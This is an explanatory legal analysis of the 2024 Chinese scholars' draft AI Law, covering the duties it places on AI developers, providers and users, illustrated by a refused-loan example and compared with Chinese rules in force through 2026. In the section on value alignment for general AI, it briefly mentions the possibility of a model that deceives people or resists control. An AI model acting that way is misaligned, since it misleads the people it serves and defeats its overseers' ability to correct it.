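# Obligations of AI developers, providers and users in the Chinese scholars' draft AI Law of 2024

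## What is the scholars' draft, and whom does it bind?

The scholars' draft is a complete proposal for a national law on artificial intelligence (AI) in China. It is not a government text and has no legal force. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), led the seven experts who wrote the draft, and they published it on 16 March 2024. Its full title, in the English translation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)*. Its nine chapters contain 96 articles and cover general principles, state support for the industry, the rights of users, the duties of developers and providers, government supervision, special uses such as medicine and the courts, international cooperation, liability, and definitions.

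Six of the drafters work at universities: Zhang at CUPL, Yang Jianjun at Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhao Jingwu at Beihang University, Han Xuzhi at East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper that covered the launch in Beijing, all seven had taken part in lawmaking before. The newspaper also reported that Chinese scholars usually put forward two or three drafts ahead of an important law. Officials may borrow from such a text or ignore it. The American research centre that translated the draft introduced it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI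 Law", which an English reader could easily take to mean an official bill.

In an article, 张 (2024), *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang argued that the law should aim to promote development and should consist of general provisions, with more detailed rules to follow step by step. In a collection of short essays, 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法*, Cheng similarly recommended that the law's articles be broad rather than detailed and leave matters such as self-driving cars to the laws of each industry.

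### National legislation at the end of 2026

Official plans for an AI law predate the scholars' draft. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers.

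The 2026 plans are cautiously worded, as quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). On 11 May the State Council undertook to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, calls for the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting but sets no date for any review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has since sounded more eager. Its spokesperson said on 31 July that it would accelerate the legislative process for the AI Law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported, and on 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no unified national law on AI. On 6 November the Standing Committee closed a session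 at which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities and water. On AI, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) recorded only the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

However, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, adding Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation and tightening its oversight of AI ethics, risks and security. Legal 500 describes the article as a statutory basis for more specific regulations, since it creates no detailed duties for companies itself. Those duties come from separate measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, ethics review and, since July 2026, companion chatbots.

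Some Chinese lawyers think this is the right order. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should legislate sector by sector first and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that AI has such varied uses that a law covering them all may end up as empty principles, whereas court cases and local experiments can supply experience for a better one. This is a serious objection to the scholars' draft, for which Zhang's group deliberately chose the general style. But Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years, published in English in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), include defining the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. Zhang's group had built its draft around the same three roles two years earlier, and by Zhi's account they still needed to be defined.

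The group does not appear to have revised its text since. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported on an "updated academic proposal" in *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*, but this was more likely the Model AI Law, a rival draft from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. MLex said the proposal had clearer fair-use rules for training open-source models and a stronger safe harbour, or limit on liability, for providers of generative AI. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law came out on 29 March 2025, according to 杨's *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法*. Zhejiang University released another rival draft in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

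### Developers, providers and users

Article 94 of the scholars' draft defines the three roles. A developer is a person or organisation that develops AI products or services, a provider is one that provides them, and a user is one that uses them. These definitions are nearly circular, but they attach each role to an activity, so one company can hold two roles or all three. Users include organisations as well as consumers, so a hospital, court or company that runs an AI system in its work has a user's duties. Article 84 requires state bodies to comply as well when they develop, provide or use AI.

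In the essays by 杨 and colleagues, Han wrote that European law starts from the moment a product goes onto the market or into service. Han thought that limit made sense for product liability, but argued that a law on supervision should follow AI along the whole chain, covering those who build and use systems as well as those who supply them. Han also held that a law can regulate only human conduct and never a technology as such, which is why the draft constantly refers to development, provision and use "activities".

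Han was concerned that defining AI simply as the simulation of intelligent behaviour by computer would bring many ordinary automated systems under the law. Article 94 therefore adds a specialised or general purpose to the definition, along with a list of uses including prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation. These additions may not narrow the definition much, because ordinary automated systems also make predictions and decisions.

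Articles 3 to 9 contain the general principles. Five of the seven bind all three roles.

| Article | Principle | Whom it binds | Core of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ethics | Developers, providers, users | Prevent and control ethical risks |
| 4 | Innovative development | The State | Support innovation, supervise prudently, assure safety |
| 5 | Fairness | Developers, providers, users | Avoid unreasonable differential treatment |
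| 6 | Transparency and explainability | Developers, providers, users | Explain a system's purpose and main workings |
| 7 | Safety and accountability | Developers, providers, users | Take necessary safety measures and bear legal liability |
| 8 | Proper use | Developers, providers, users | Obey the law and ethical norms; do no harm to the public interest or to others' rights |
| 9 | Human intervention | Developers, providers | Assess and explain safety risks; set up human supervision and audits |

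On their own, the principles contain few requirements that an inspector could check. Articles 3, 6, 7 and 9 require action "in accordance with law", so what they require depends on other rules, and Article 6 calls for explanations only "in an appropriate manner". Article 5 is firmer because it bans unreasonable differential treatment outright, but someone still has to decide what is unreasonable.

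The omission of users from Article 9 is harder to defend. A user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, is often best placed to notice that a system has gone wrong in a particular case and to overrule it. The drafters understandably addressed developers and providers, who have to build in the means of supervision before anyone can exercise it. Later articles restrain particular users, including courts and employers, but none puts a general duty of human supervision on users.

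### A refused loan

In an example of how the roles work, a company trains a foundation model, a large general model on which others can build AI products. A software vendor uses it to build a credit-scoring system. A bank uses that system to decide on loans and turns down an applicant who sent in an ordinary form.

The model company is a developer, and it also becomes a provider when it supplies the model to the vendor. The vendor has all three roles because it uses the foundation model, develops the scoring system and provides that system to the bank. If the bank retrains the system on its own loan records, it probably becomes a developer too.

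The bank is a user, but it may also be a provider. It arguably provides an AI service to its customers if its app returns the system's decision within seconds, whereas if a loan officer reads the score and then decides, the bank provides loans and only uses AI. Article 94 offers no test for deciding whether the bank is a provider, such as whose name the service carries. The classification matters because a provider must set up human supervision under Article 9, and affected people have a right to an explanation from the provider. If the bank is only a user, the applicant would have to request that explanation from a vendor whose name may not appear on the bank's letter.

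The applicant is neither a provider nor a user, and owes no duties under the draft. Although Chapter III, on rights, is titled "Protection of Users' Rights and Interests", Article 35 gives rights to any person or organisation whose legitimate interests an AI product may significantly affect, whether or not they use it.

### Reach abroad and exclusions

Article 2 applies the law to all development, provision and use of AI within China, and to activities outside it that may affect China's national security, its public interest, or the rights and interests of people and organisations there. "Outside" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to the translator's note in Zhang and colleagues. The law would therefore cover the model company even if it were in Singapore, provided its model could affect the bank's customers.

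Han called this protective jurisdiction and compared it to the European Union's AI Act, which applies when people use a system's output in the EU. The draft's test looks wider. Because Article 2 uses the word "may", it covers an activity before it has had any effect, and it does not require that the company aim its product at China or that anyone there use the output. Enforcement against a firm with no staff or assets in China would be difficult, because the draft does not require foreign firms to appoint a representative there. Xu told Global Times that the draft adds no obligations for foreign companies operating in China beyond the existing rules on foreign investment.

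Under Article 95, the law does not apply to a natural person's use of AI for personal or family affairs, to scientific research on AI, or to free and open-source AI. The article leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Han gave reasons for all four exceptions in the essays by 杨 and colleagues.

Han observed that private use is now common and that some people even train large models to suit their own needs. In Han's view, the AI law should concentrate on relations between parties of unequal digital ability, while the Civil Code can govern private affairs. China's Personal Information Protection Law and the EU's AI Act contain similar exceptions. Read literally, the exclusion could put private chatbot users outside the law altogether, and they would lose their rights against the provider. Han's reasoning supports a narrower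 reading, under which these users would owe no duties but the provider would keep all of its own, because the two have unequal digital ability.

Han wanted to separate research from development, although Chinese combines the two in a single word (研发), much like the English "R&D". If the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, and innovation would suffer. Under Han's test, the law covers development only if a resulting product or service eventually reaches a third party or the public. Article 95 does not include this test, which would be awkward to apply because a laboratory that trains a model as an experiment may decide to sell it only a year later, long after choosing the training data.

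Han defended the open-source exclusion by arguing that people who release an open model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) reported that Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave much the same reason for the open-source exemption contained in a Supreme People's Court opinion of September 2026.

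Han described the exclusion as one for the act of providing, but the wording of Article 95 is broader and excludes "free and open-source AI" as such. In the loan example, both readings exclude a model company that gives its model away under an open licence, even if the model is very large, while the law still covers a vendor that charges for its scoring system. If the bank adopts a free, open-source scoring tool, it still has a user's duties on Han's reading, but on the literal wording the law does not cover its use of the tool, and the applicant loses the protection of Article 35.

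Han wrote that the draft excludes military AI because armed forces could not perform all the duties in it and could hardly report to a civilian department or submit to its supervision. The exclusion covers only activities for military development and use, so a company that sold the same model to the army and to the vendor would still have to comply with the law for the sale to the vendor.

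## What must every developer and provider do?

Articles 41 to 49 of the scholars' draft set out the general duties, and Articles 24 and 33 add two more. These duties apply to every developer or provider within the law's scope, however harmless its product. Critical AI, which includes large foundation models and AI in critical infrastructure, is subject to further duties. In the loan example, the general duties always apply to the model company and the software vendor, and sometimes to the bank.

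### Training data

Article 45 applies only to developers. They must take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their training data and to make their datasets more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A developer that finds legally prohibited information in the data must take "necessary measures", which the article does not specify. The article sets no minimum quality and does not require developers to search for prohibited material. An inspector would therefore have trouble faulting a developer that had done a little rather than nothing.

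Accurate data can also produce an unfair system. The vendor's loan records may be correct and still reflect years of loan officers turning down people from poorer districts. A system trained on those records could repeat the pattern. The draft deals with this kind of bias only later, in the risk assessment.

Under Article 24, a developer may train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment. The use must differ from the data's original purpose or function, and it must not affect the data's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In return, the developer must conspicuously mark the source of the data. The drafter Cheng Ying explained the reasons for such an exception in the essays by 杨 and colleagues. Surveys had found that Chinese companies train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets draw mainly on local government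 portals and major news sites, while copyright keeps out commercial data and academic collections such as CNKI. Cheng added that developers should still respect an author's right to be named, which is probably the reason for the marking duty.

A developer can easily mark the sources of a few thousand photographs, but it is hard to see how one would do so for a foundation model trained on billions of web pages. Article 24 does not specify whether the marks belong in a published list, in the dataset or in the model's answers. It is also unclear whether a developer who fails to mark its sources loses the exception. The wording suggests that it does not, because the marking duty comes after the definition of reasonable use and is not part of it.

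China's generative AI measures, in force since 2023, already require lawful training data, according to Legal 500. The draft would also specify when developers can lawfully use copyrighted data without a license, which they need more than another general requirement to follow the law.

### Security checks and the risk assessment

Developers and providers share the pre-launch duties. Under Article 41, both must regularly inspect open-source frameworks, basic software and hardware, and the environments their AI runs in. They must also watch for attacks in real time and keep logs for a period that the draft leaves to other rules. The inspections partly make up for the exclusion of free and open-source AI, because a vendor that builds on a free component must check it for vulnerabilities.

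Article 42 requires a company to carry out a security risk assessment before it provides its product. The Chinese word for "security", 安全, also means "safety", according to the translator's note in Zhang and colleagues, and the assessment covers much more than hacking. It must address possible bias or discrimination, effects on the public interest and on individuals' rights, and security risks. It must also record whether the company carried out ethics review as the law requires, and whether its protective measures are lawful, effective and appropriate to the level of risk.

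A company may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It must repeat the assessment after "significant changes" to the product, and keep the report and a record of how it handled the findings for at least three years. It does not have to publish the report, send it to a government department or wait for approval, although for critical AI the draft adds a yearly assessment and a report to the authorities. Article 42 does not itself forbid a launch when the assessment finds serious bias, but the ban on unreasonable differential treatment in Article 5 would still apply.

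The article names developers and providers together without specifying how they divide the work when they are different firms. The most workable reading is that each firm assesses what it supplies. The model company can test its model for general bias, but it may not know that anyone will use the model for lending. The vendor knows the purpose but has not seen the foundation model's training data, and neither firm knows what cut-off score the bank will choose. Article 33 requires developers to help providers inform their users, but the draft does not require them to help with a provider's assessment, so the vendor would have to get the model company's test results by contract.

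The duty arises before a company provides products or services, so it may not cover a bank that builds its own scoring system for internal use, even though applicants face the same risk of bias whoever built the system.

Under Article 49, developers and providers must also obtain any licence that other laws require, though the article does not create a new one. Foreign investors must follow the rules on foreign investment.

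### Assessment and ethics review under the rules in force

The binding rules on assessment cover fewer products than Article 42 would, but they often involve the authorities directly. The generative AI measures apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. According to Legal 500, providers of services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the regulator and, where applicable, undergo a security assessment before launch. Under the rules on companion chatbots, a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator after a major technical change, or when the service reaches a certain size, such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article 42 gives no such figures and does not define a significant change. Its advantage is that it would cover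 more products, such as a scoring system that a vendor sells only to banks.

Binding rules on ethics have overtaken the draft. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten government departments had issued trial measures on AI ethics review. The measures took effect on 20 March 2026 and cover AI research and development that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If it has no committee, or the committee cannot do the review, it must apply to an outside service centre.

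The head of a project submits its data sources, algorithms, intended users, risk assessment and emergency plan. In the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee decides within 30 days, or longer in complex cases. It can approve the project, refuse it or send it back for changes. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text of the measures requires another review after the applicant makes the changes. The committee generally reviews approved projects at least every 12 months and can suspend or stop them.

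Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, whom the authorities convene. 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, listed the three categories: human-machine systems that strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are safety or health risks. A company can skip the second review if its product already goes through filing or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process includes ethical compliance.

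By comparison, Article 42 only requires a company to record whether it carried out ethics review "in accordance with law". The 2026 measures are also stricter because they cover scientific research, which the scholars' draft excludes. If the draft became law alongside the measures, a vendor might have to examine bias twice, once for its ethics committee and once for its risk assessment. Cheng noted in the 2024 essays that companies already complained of overlap between the assessment of large models and ethics review. Cheng called for a single system, but Article 42 keeps the two separate.

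### Information for users and control of misuse

Once the product is on the market, the provider has most of the duties. Article 33 lists what the provider must tell users "in an appropriate manner". In the loan example, the vendor would have to tell the bank the following.

| Information under Article 33 | What it could mean for the scoring system |
|---|---|
| Provider's name, contact details and how to obtain information | Whom the bank should contact with questions about the system |
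| Functions, purposes and main operating mechanisms | The system predicts missed payments, and from what kinds of data |
| Limitations, potential risks and possible impact on users' rights and interests | The system performs poorly for applicants with short credit histories |
| Licensing or public filing information | A filing number, if other rules require filing |
| Users' rights and channels for remedies | How the bank can complain or have an error corrected |
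| Anything else that laws or administrative regulations prescribe | Any extra information that financial rules demand |

The list is useful but leaves out training data and test results, which the bank would need to judge the system for itself. It is also meant for users, so it does not help the applicant.

Article 46 requires providers to make clear who a product is for, and on what occasions and for what purposes people should use it. If a provider discovers that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions or ending the service. It must then keep records and report the matter to the oversight department, meaning whichever existing government department supervises AI in that field. The article does not limit reporting to serious offences. The duty begins only when the provider discovers the violation, so a vendor whose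 software runs on the bank's own servers may never learn how the bank uses it.

Article 47 of the draft requires providers of AI services to take steps to prevent "false and harmful information" and other prohibited content. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it and report it. The generative AI measures already require services offered to the public to prevent unlawful and discriminatory content and handle complaints, so Article 47 would mainly extend existing duties to AI services that those measures don't cover.

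### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 48 requires providers to put invisible identifiers, hidden marks that make content traceable, in the content of all their products and services, and to keep those marks readable and secure. Visible identifiers are required only where the public might be confused or misled, and they must not interfere with use. Read literally, the article requires a hidden mark even in a credit score, but the drafters probably had text, images, sound and video in mind.

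The deepfake rules in force since January 2023 already required unobtrusive labels and logs, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher. Detailed labelling measures have also applied since 1 September 2025, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces them in English. They specify where visible labels go in each medium, such as on the opening screen of a video. Hidden labels go in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them, although metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot of a labelled image.

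The measures also bind companies that Article 48 does not mention. Online platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and visibly mark content as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if neither applies but the platform detects traces of AI. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* shows that a binding national standard counts supply to the public through programming interfaces as providing a service. A model company therefore cannot avoid the duty merely because customers reach its model through other software.

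The draft is stricter than the labelling measures on two points. The measures let a provider supply content without visible labels at a user's request if the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months, but Article 48 of the draft has no such exception. Article 48 also bans anyone from using technical means to remove, alter or hide an identifier, whereas the measures ban only malicious removal. The narrower ban seems more sensible, since an archivist converting old files might strip out metadata without meaning to deceive anybody. The measures also prohibit forging labels and supplying tools for malicious removal, which Article 48 does not.

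*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") criticises the labelling measures for giving overlapping duties to different parties, setting inconsistent standards for performing them and lacking remedies. Article 48 avoids the overlap by putting the labelling duty on providers alone, but it has no remedy for wrong labels either. The internet regulator has begun enforcing the rules. Legal 500 reports that a national campaign in April 2026 targeted missing labels, failures to file and poor control of training data.

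### Incidents and insurance

Article 43 requires developers and providers to deal with an AI security incident immediately, and to report a major one "promptly" to the oversight department. It sets no fixed deadline, does not define "incident" or "major", and leaves the reporting procedure to departments of the State Council. Suppose a faulty update makes the vendor's system refuse every applicant from one city for a week. The model company and the vendor might both report the fault, or each might wait for the other. The bank would probably notice the problem first, but if it is only a user, this article does not require it to report.

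China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, are much stricter about how quickly incidents must be reported. Operators have at most one hour if an incident involves critical information infrastructure. Central government and Party bodies have two hours, and other operators have four, according to the internet regulator's official question-and-answer document, published by Huanqiu as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025).

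*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, says the incidents an ordinary company must report include a leak of more than one million people's personal information or direct economic losses above RMB 5 million. The operator may report the basic facts first and add the causes later, but must submit a full review within 30 days of finishing its response. Its contracts must also require service providers to tell it promptly about incidents they detect. That would give the bank a way to learn of the faulty update from its vendor, which Article 43 does not provide.

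However, the update might not qualify as a cybersecurity incident. The rules cover software defects that harm networks, data or business applications, but a week of wrong refusals could fall below every threshold. A system that discriminates while working as designed is even less likely to qualify. The draft's term "AI security incident" could cover both cases if the State Council's departments defined it that way, since 安全 means both "safety" and "security".

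Article 44 applies to companies that insure their AI, which the draft encourages but does not require. Its English heading refers to the safety of "insurance policyholders", which makes little sense because the company is normally the policyholder. Yang Jianjun's list of the draft's duties, in the essays by 杨 and colleagues, uses the term 保险标的, meaning the thing insured. On this reading, the company must keep its insured AI safe. The insurer may inspect the AI as the contract allows and recommend improvements in writing. If the company neglects its duty, the insurer may raise the premium or end the contract.

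### Fines and reductions

Article 82 applies the same two levels of penalty to a breach of any duty in the law.

| | Ordinary violation | Serious violation |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Order to correct, warning and confiscation of illegal income; a fine of up to RMB 1 million if it refuses to correct | Order to correct and confiscation of illegal income; a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover; possible suspension of business or loss of licences |
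| Managers and staff directly responsible | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | RMB 100,000 to 1 million; possible temporary ban from senior posts |

A company that corrects an ordinary violation when told to pays no fine, though it loses any illegal income. The maximum fine for a serious violation is uncertain because the draft sets two ceilings, RMB 50 million (about $7 million at the translator's 2024 exchange rate) "or" 5% of the previous year's turnover, without specifying which prevails. The two are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion. For a company with a turnover of RMB 2 billion, 5% is RMB 100 million, twice the fixed ceiling. For one with a turnover of RMB 20 million, 5% is only RMB 1 million, while the fixed ceiling is two and a half times its yearly turnover. Zhong Lun describes the same pair of ceilings in China's Personal Information Protection Law, so the drafters had a precedent.

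Article 83 requires the authorities to weigh the nature, gravity, duration and consequences of the offence; the company's size, turnover and market share; its profit from the violation; its efforts to limit the damage; its cooperation; and its past compliance. Because the draft does not define a "serious" violation, much would depend on how officials use these factors.

Under Article 93, the authorities may reduce or waive administrative penalties for a developer, provider or user that has a working system for managing AI risks, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts the penalty. Having to accept the penalty could discourage a company from contesting a doubtful finding. Developers and providers, but not users, may also receive lighter criminal penalties if they admit guilt. Zhang's essay in the same collection had included users in the criminal relief.

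The incident-reporting rules are more specific than Article 93, which does not describe what an adequate compliance system contains. According to Zhong Lun, an operator may receive a lighter penalty or none under these rules if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time.

### Small firms

Cheng argued in the essays that China should lighten or waive some duties for small and medium-sized firms. These firms have less computing power, data and technical expertise than large companies and find it harder to recruit. Surveys also showed that they generally knew little about the rules. Treating every firm alike could therefore give large companies a competitive advantage. Cheng proposed simpler filing, fewer items to register, and easier terms for entering and paying for regulatory testing schemes.

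Although Cheng helped to write it, the draft contains almost none of this. Article 41 makes countermeasures proportionate to the risk, the state of technology and the cost of implementation, which should help small firms, although the article doesn't mention them. Article 83 takes a firm's size into account only when the firm already faces a penalty. Other articles provide for small firms to have access to public computing power and data, but a five-person company would still have to write a risk assessment, monitor attacks in real time and mark its content.

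Zhang's essay offers a partial reply, which is that the draft spares ordinary developers and providers by concentrating the heaviest duties on critical AI. This helps a small company with a low-risk product, but small companies can make critical AI too. Size alone is also a poor basis for exemption, since a tiny vendor's scoring system can wrongly refuse thousands of people. Most of Cheng's proposals avoid that problem because they would reduce paperwork and fees but leave the safeguards in place. The 2026 ethics measures take a similar approach. Under them, small firms are to get more support with ethics review, partly to lower the cost of compliance, according to 中国电子报. A committee can also use a simplified procedure, with as few as two reviewers, for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.

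## What more must makers of critical AI, foundation models and general AI do?

The scholars' draft places further duties on the developers and providers of critical AI, on top of the general ones. Article 50, in the English text of Zhang and colleagues, lists four classes:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, such as the control systems of a power grid
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
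- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" in computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations may add

In the loan example, the model company may belong to the third class, depending on where officials set the level. A refused loan mainly affects someone's finances, so the vendor's scoring system probably isn't critical AI unless officials treat discriminatory refusals as an injury to dignity.

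### How the state identifies critical AI

Under Article 61, the oversight departments write standards for grading AI by its economic and social importance and the harm it could do. Article 62 requires the state to identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider that receives notice has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. Under Article 53, the department then has 30 working days to file the registration or ask for more material. The article gives the department no power to refuse, and the provider does not have to withdraw its product while it waits.

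Registration should therefore take less than eight weeks, but the draft sets no deadline for officials to identify a system beforehand, and a company does not have to tell them that its system might qualify. If the model company releases a model in March and receives its notice in September, the model could be in use for six months under the general duties alone.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues read the draft this way in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, and treat the delay as an advantage because it spares companies compliance costs at an early stage. The wording of the draft is less clear. Article 50 defines critical AI by its characteristics, and only the seven-day period in Article 53 depends on a notice, so a diagnostic system that plainly affects patients' lives would be critical AI from its first day. Article 51 also requires companies to plan and build security measures at the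 same time as the critical AI itself, which they cannot do if they learn of its status only after launch. Wang and colleagues' reading works better for foundation models, since no developer can know that its model has reached an unpublished level.

### The missing threshold for foundation models

AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, called the criteria for critical AI vague and pointed out that Article 50 does not specify the level for foundation models. By contrast, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that these include models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A model can also qualify if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European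 Commission decides that it is equivalent. Developers can estimate the computing total before training begins, so they usually know by then whether a model will exceed the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep such a number out of a statute, because it would soon be out of date and a limit on training compute alone misses smaller models that millions of people use. Article 50 could cover those models because scale of use is also one of its criteria. But the article does not make clear whether a model must reach all three levels or only one. If it must reach all three, no foundation model could qualify at launch, when it has hardly any users. In the essays by 杨 and colleagues, Zhang instead describes this class in terms of a model's level of capability, which Article 50 does not mention.

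The oversight departments could solve much of this by publishing a figure in the grading standards and updating it every year. Article 61 would allow that, but it does not require a figure or set a date for the first standards.

### The added duties

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Developers and providers | Plan, build and use security measures together with the AI |
| 51 | Developers, providers and users | Give priority to secure and trustworthy equipment and information services when buying |
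| 51 | Developers | Write rules for data labelling and audit the work |
| 52 | Developers and providers | Set up a security unit and appoint a person responsible for AI protection |
| 54 | Developers and providers | Assess security risks at least once a year, correct problems and report to the oversight department |
| 55 | Developers and providers | Monitor risks, disclose them to users and give users the means to supervise the system |
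| 56 | Developers and providers | Keep an emergency plan, follow it in an incident and report the incident |
| 57 | Developers and providers | Report a merger, division or dissolution and deal with the AI as the department requires |

Data labelling here means attaching descriptions to training examples, such as marking which X-rays show a tumour, not putting labels on AI-generated content. Article 51 aims for fair, accurate and truthful labelling, and an inspector could at least check whether the developer has written rules and an audit procedure.

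The yearly assessment goes well beyond the ordinary security risk assessment, which a company repeats only after a significant change and may keep to itself. The company may still do the yearly assessment itself, so it could rate itself too generously. Article 62 provides an outside check through random inspections and tests, with third-party audits when necessary. The state must also run regular emergency drills for providers of critical AI.

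Article 56 requires a report of any AI security incident involving critical AI, whereas the general rule covers only major incidents. A company may interrupt the system in an emergency but must restore it promptly once it has removed the risk. Prompt restoration is sensible for a hospital or power grid, where a long shutdown can also cause harm.

Article 52 requires a company to publish the contact details of its responsible person and to report that person's name to the department. This gives outsiders someone to contact, though it could turn one employee into a scapegoat. The article does not guarantee the person enough authority to delay a launch.

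Article 55 partly makes up for the lack of a general duty on users to supervise AI. The maker of a diagnostic system must design it so that a doctor can supervise it effectively, perhaps by showing which part of a scan led to the result, but the article does not require the doctor to supervise it.

Article 57 covers companies that cease to exist while others still depend on their AI. For example, if the maker of a hospital's AI system dissolves, the department could require it to transfer the system to another firm or shut it down safely. The power is broad because the article doesn't list the orders the department may give. It also doesn't protect a buyer who has already paid for the system.

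### Value alignment for general AI

Article 77 adds a separate duty for developers of general AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities applicable in multiple fields. The Chinese term can also mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but the definition does not require human-level ability. AI Safety in China noted this difference from many Western definitions. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers medical questions could qualify.

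These developers must ensure that their systems are safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means shaping a system's behaviour to match human values and intentions. They must also make general AI more transparent and explainable, assess its safety regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the oversight department.

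Article 77 applies without a notice from the state, so it could cover part of the period before officials identify a foundation model as critical AI, if the model is broad enough to fall under the article. However, the article applies only to developers, and "regularly" could mean every month or every three years. It does not require a developer to report before launch or to stop if the assessment goes badly.

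The draft also leaves open which values a developer should use and how it should test for them. A preprint from the same month, which AI Safety in China summarised, describes a modest alignment method. Researchers from Microsoft Research Asia, Xiamen University and other institutions built a library of safety guidelines, and their method adds the most relevant ones to a user's request before the model answers. The library covers subjects such as physical harm, privacy and illegal activities, and mostly omits the dangers of very advanced AI. A developer could adopt this method and plausibly claim to have used value alignment without testing whether its model would deceive people or resist control.

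### Designation or a licence

The rival Model AI Law would check the riskiest activities before they begin. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a system of licences and registration based on a "negative list" of activities. In the essays by 杨 and colleagues, Zhou Hui explained how the list works in version 2.0. Anyone who develops or provides AI on the list needs a licence first. Other providers must file with the regulator once they reach a certain number of users, but smaller providers and firms that only develop AI need not file.

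The Model AI Law also calls for a dedicated AI regulator, as Legal 500 notes, whereas the scholars' draft relies on existing departments. The two also differ on licences, but not completely, since Article 49 of the scholars' draft preserves any licence that another law requires.

Zhang and Cheng both argued that the heaviest duties should not apply to ordinary AI. Cheng described China as a leading country that is still catching up and warned that uniform regulation could slow it further. Cheng's examples to follow were the EU's AI Act, which applies most of its duties only to high-risk AI, and the American executive order of 2023, which required disclosures only for models more capable than GPT-4. The scholars' draft is not especially light by that standard, because it requires a risk assessment, logs and real-time monitoring for attacks even for a harmless product.

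Wang and colleagues also favour the flexibility of the scholars' draft, even though at least four of the five helped write version 3.0 of the rival draft. The general duties apply to companies from the start, so their statement that companies have compliance duties only after designation can be true only of the added duties.

Zhou defended the negative list by arguing that unclear standards for grading risk raise companies' costs and make it hard for them to plan. This is a fair criticism of the scholars' draft, because a developer can check a list before it invests but cannot know in advance what officials will decide. However, a list will omit any activity that nobody foresaw, while designation allows the state to respond when an apparently harmless system turns out to be dangerous.

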